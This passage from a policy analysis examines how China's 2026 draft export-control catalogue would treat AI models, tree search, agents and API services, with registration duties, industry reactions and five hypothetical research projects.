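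The exclusion is narrower than the American ones for published information and fundamental research, because it applies only to technology that is already public. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models already released are outside the controls, while future releases would qualify for automatic licenses. A developer who wants to publish the weights of a new top-ten model would therefore have to file first. According to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry expects these exports to go ahead more or less as soon as the developer reports them.

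Automatic licenses would also be available to Chinese companies that run their own data centers abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources, or help set international standards. The ministry's list includes open-source releases but not new academic papers, so it may be unclear whether sending a foreign journal a paper on an unpublished search method for a very large model counts as an export. The list is not exhaustive, so the final text could settle this.

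For services, the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to a place outside it:

| How a foreign customer gets the model | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API), website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| Full model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Eligible for an automatic license |
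| Other local deployment abroad | License |

As under the American control on weights, a foreign customer could run best-of-N on a company's restricted model. The company could also run a secret tree search on its servers in China and send back only the final answer. In both cases the model and the company's methods stay in China.

But a foreign laboratory could still gain some of the capability from the model's answers. It could collect thousands of solutions through the API, check them, and train its own model on the correct ones. This is the cycle in Project E with a different company's model as the generator. The export controls would not apply to this training, though the company's terms of service might.

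### Free research at home

The ministries base the draft catalogue on China's Foreign Trade Law and the country's rules on importing and exporting technology. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore study tree search on a model of any size, train the next model on the results and use it throughout China without an export license. It could also hire more researchers to find better search methods, which the separate draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent.

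The ministry says its aims include preventing misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. Export controls can help prevent misuse by keeping a tool for writing malicious code from foreign criminals. They do less to keep AI under human control, because developers can lose control of a dangerous model without exporting it.

### Registration before the rule takes effect

The license requirements are still a proposal, but one duty applied from the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register on a government website beforehand. Exports that had begun but were not complete on October 16 are included. Registration is required in four situations:

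1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner of the technology, or whoever controls that owner, changes to a foreign party.
4. The ministry specifically asks for registration.

Exporters have to identify the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and can consult the ministries if they have difficulty. The third situation could matter to a small company that sells search software, because a foreign takeover would require registration even if the code never left China. The first three situations don't include showing controlled code to a foreign employee, which the American rules do cover.

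MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek had also registered and gone ahead. These cases suggest that registration doesn't have to delay a release for long, though both are leading companies with more legal staff than most developers of search tools.

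### Reactions

Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted companies, research institutes and trade groups. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, took part and told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting some of the AI entries to match new developments and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. They wanted the next step to be clearer instructions on how to apply the rules. The lack of such instructions is a substantial gap for an exporter who has to judge whether a program performs "20-step task decomposition".

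Outside China, commentators paid more attention to trade. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) summarizes three reactions. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, thought the draft was broad and would take time to assess, but noted that an export control is usually not a ban. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States might retaliate. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, pointed out that registration could affect investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology transfers.

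Chinese analysts defended the draft in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. They argued that China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it, so it needs to update its catalogue regularly to protect national security. The ministry says the revision isn't aimed at any country, but it promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the destination could still matter.

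The public could comment until November 15. On October 28, Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's website. The previous revision took a year from draft to final text. The registration duty has no end date of its own.

### The five test projects

Suppose that each project takes place in China and the people behind it want to share their work abroad.

| Project | Under the 2026 draft |
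|---|---|
| A: theorem about tree search | Not covered: no large model or agent |
| B: planner for chemists | Probably not covered, depending on how officials count steps |
| C: search library | Not covered once public; a private version for very large models might be |
| D: process reward model | Usually not covered: too small |
| E: training on search results | Free in China; sending the new model abroad needs a license if it passes a threshold |

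The researcher in **Project A** could send the proof to anyone. Even if a laboratory later used it to speed up search over a top-ten model, the proof wouldn't count as technology for large models, because it is a theorem about trees.

For **Project B**, it matters whether the agent thresholds apply together. The planner breaks a target molecule into simpler ones, and a long synthesis may take more than 20 reactions. An official who treated the planner as an agent could say that it performs 20-step task decomposition. If an agent must also work in a group of 60 and use 200 tools, the planner falls far short of the thresholds. The draft's biomedical items, on pathogens, cell and gene therapy, and a class of drugs made from short strands of genetic material, would not ordinarily cover it either.

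The draft does not cover the published library in Project C, whatever the user connects to it. The agent entry could cover a company's private version if the company added an unpublished method for coordinating 100 agents, but it would not cover a private rule for improving school timetables.

In **Project D**, whether the group needs a license depends more on the scorer's size than on the computation used to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning takes little computation, but a scorer built from an open-weight model with 2 trillion parameters would still have 2 trillion parameters, so the group might need an automatic license to publish it. A scorer with 7 billion parameters would not need one, even if it guided a search over a much larger model.

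The laboratory in **Project E** could run its search, train the new model and sell access to it worldwide through an API. Giving the full weights of a top-ten model to one foreign customer would ordinarily require a license that officials might refuse, but publishing the same weights for everyone would require only an automatic license. If the laboratory had trained the model on core data, it could not export the model at all, regardless of its size or how much search went into it.
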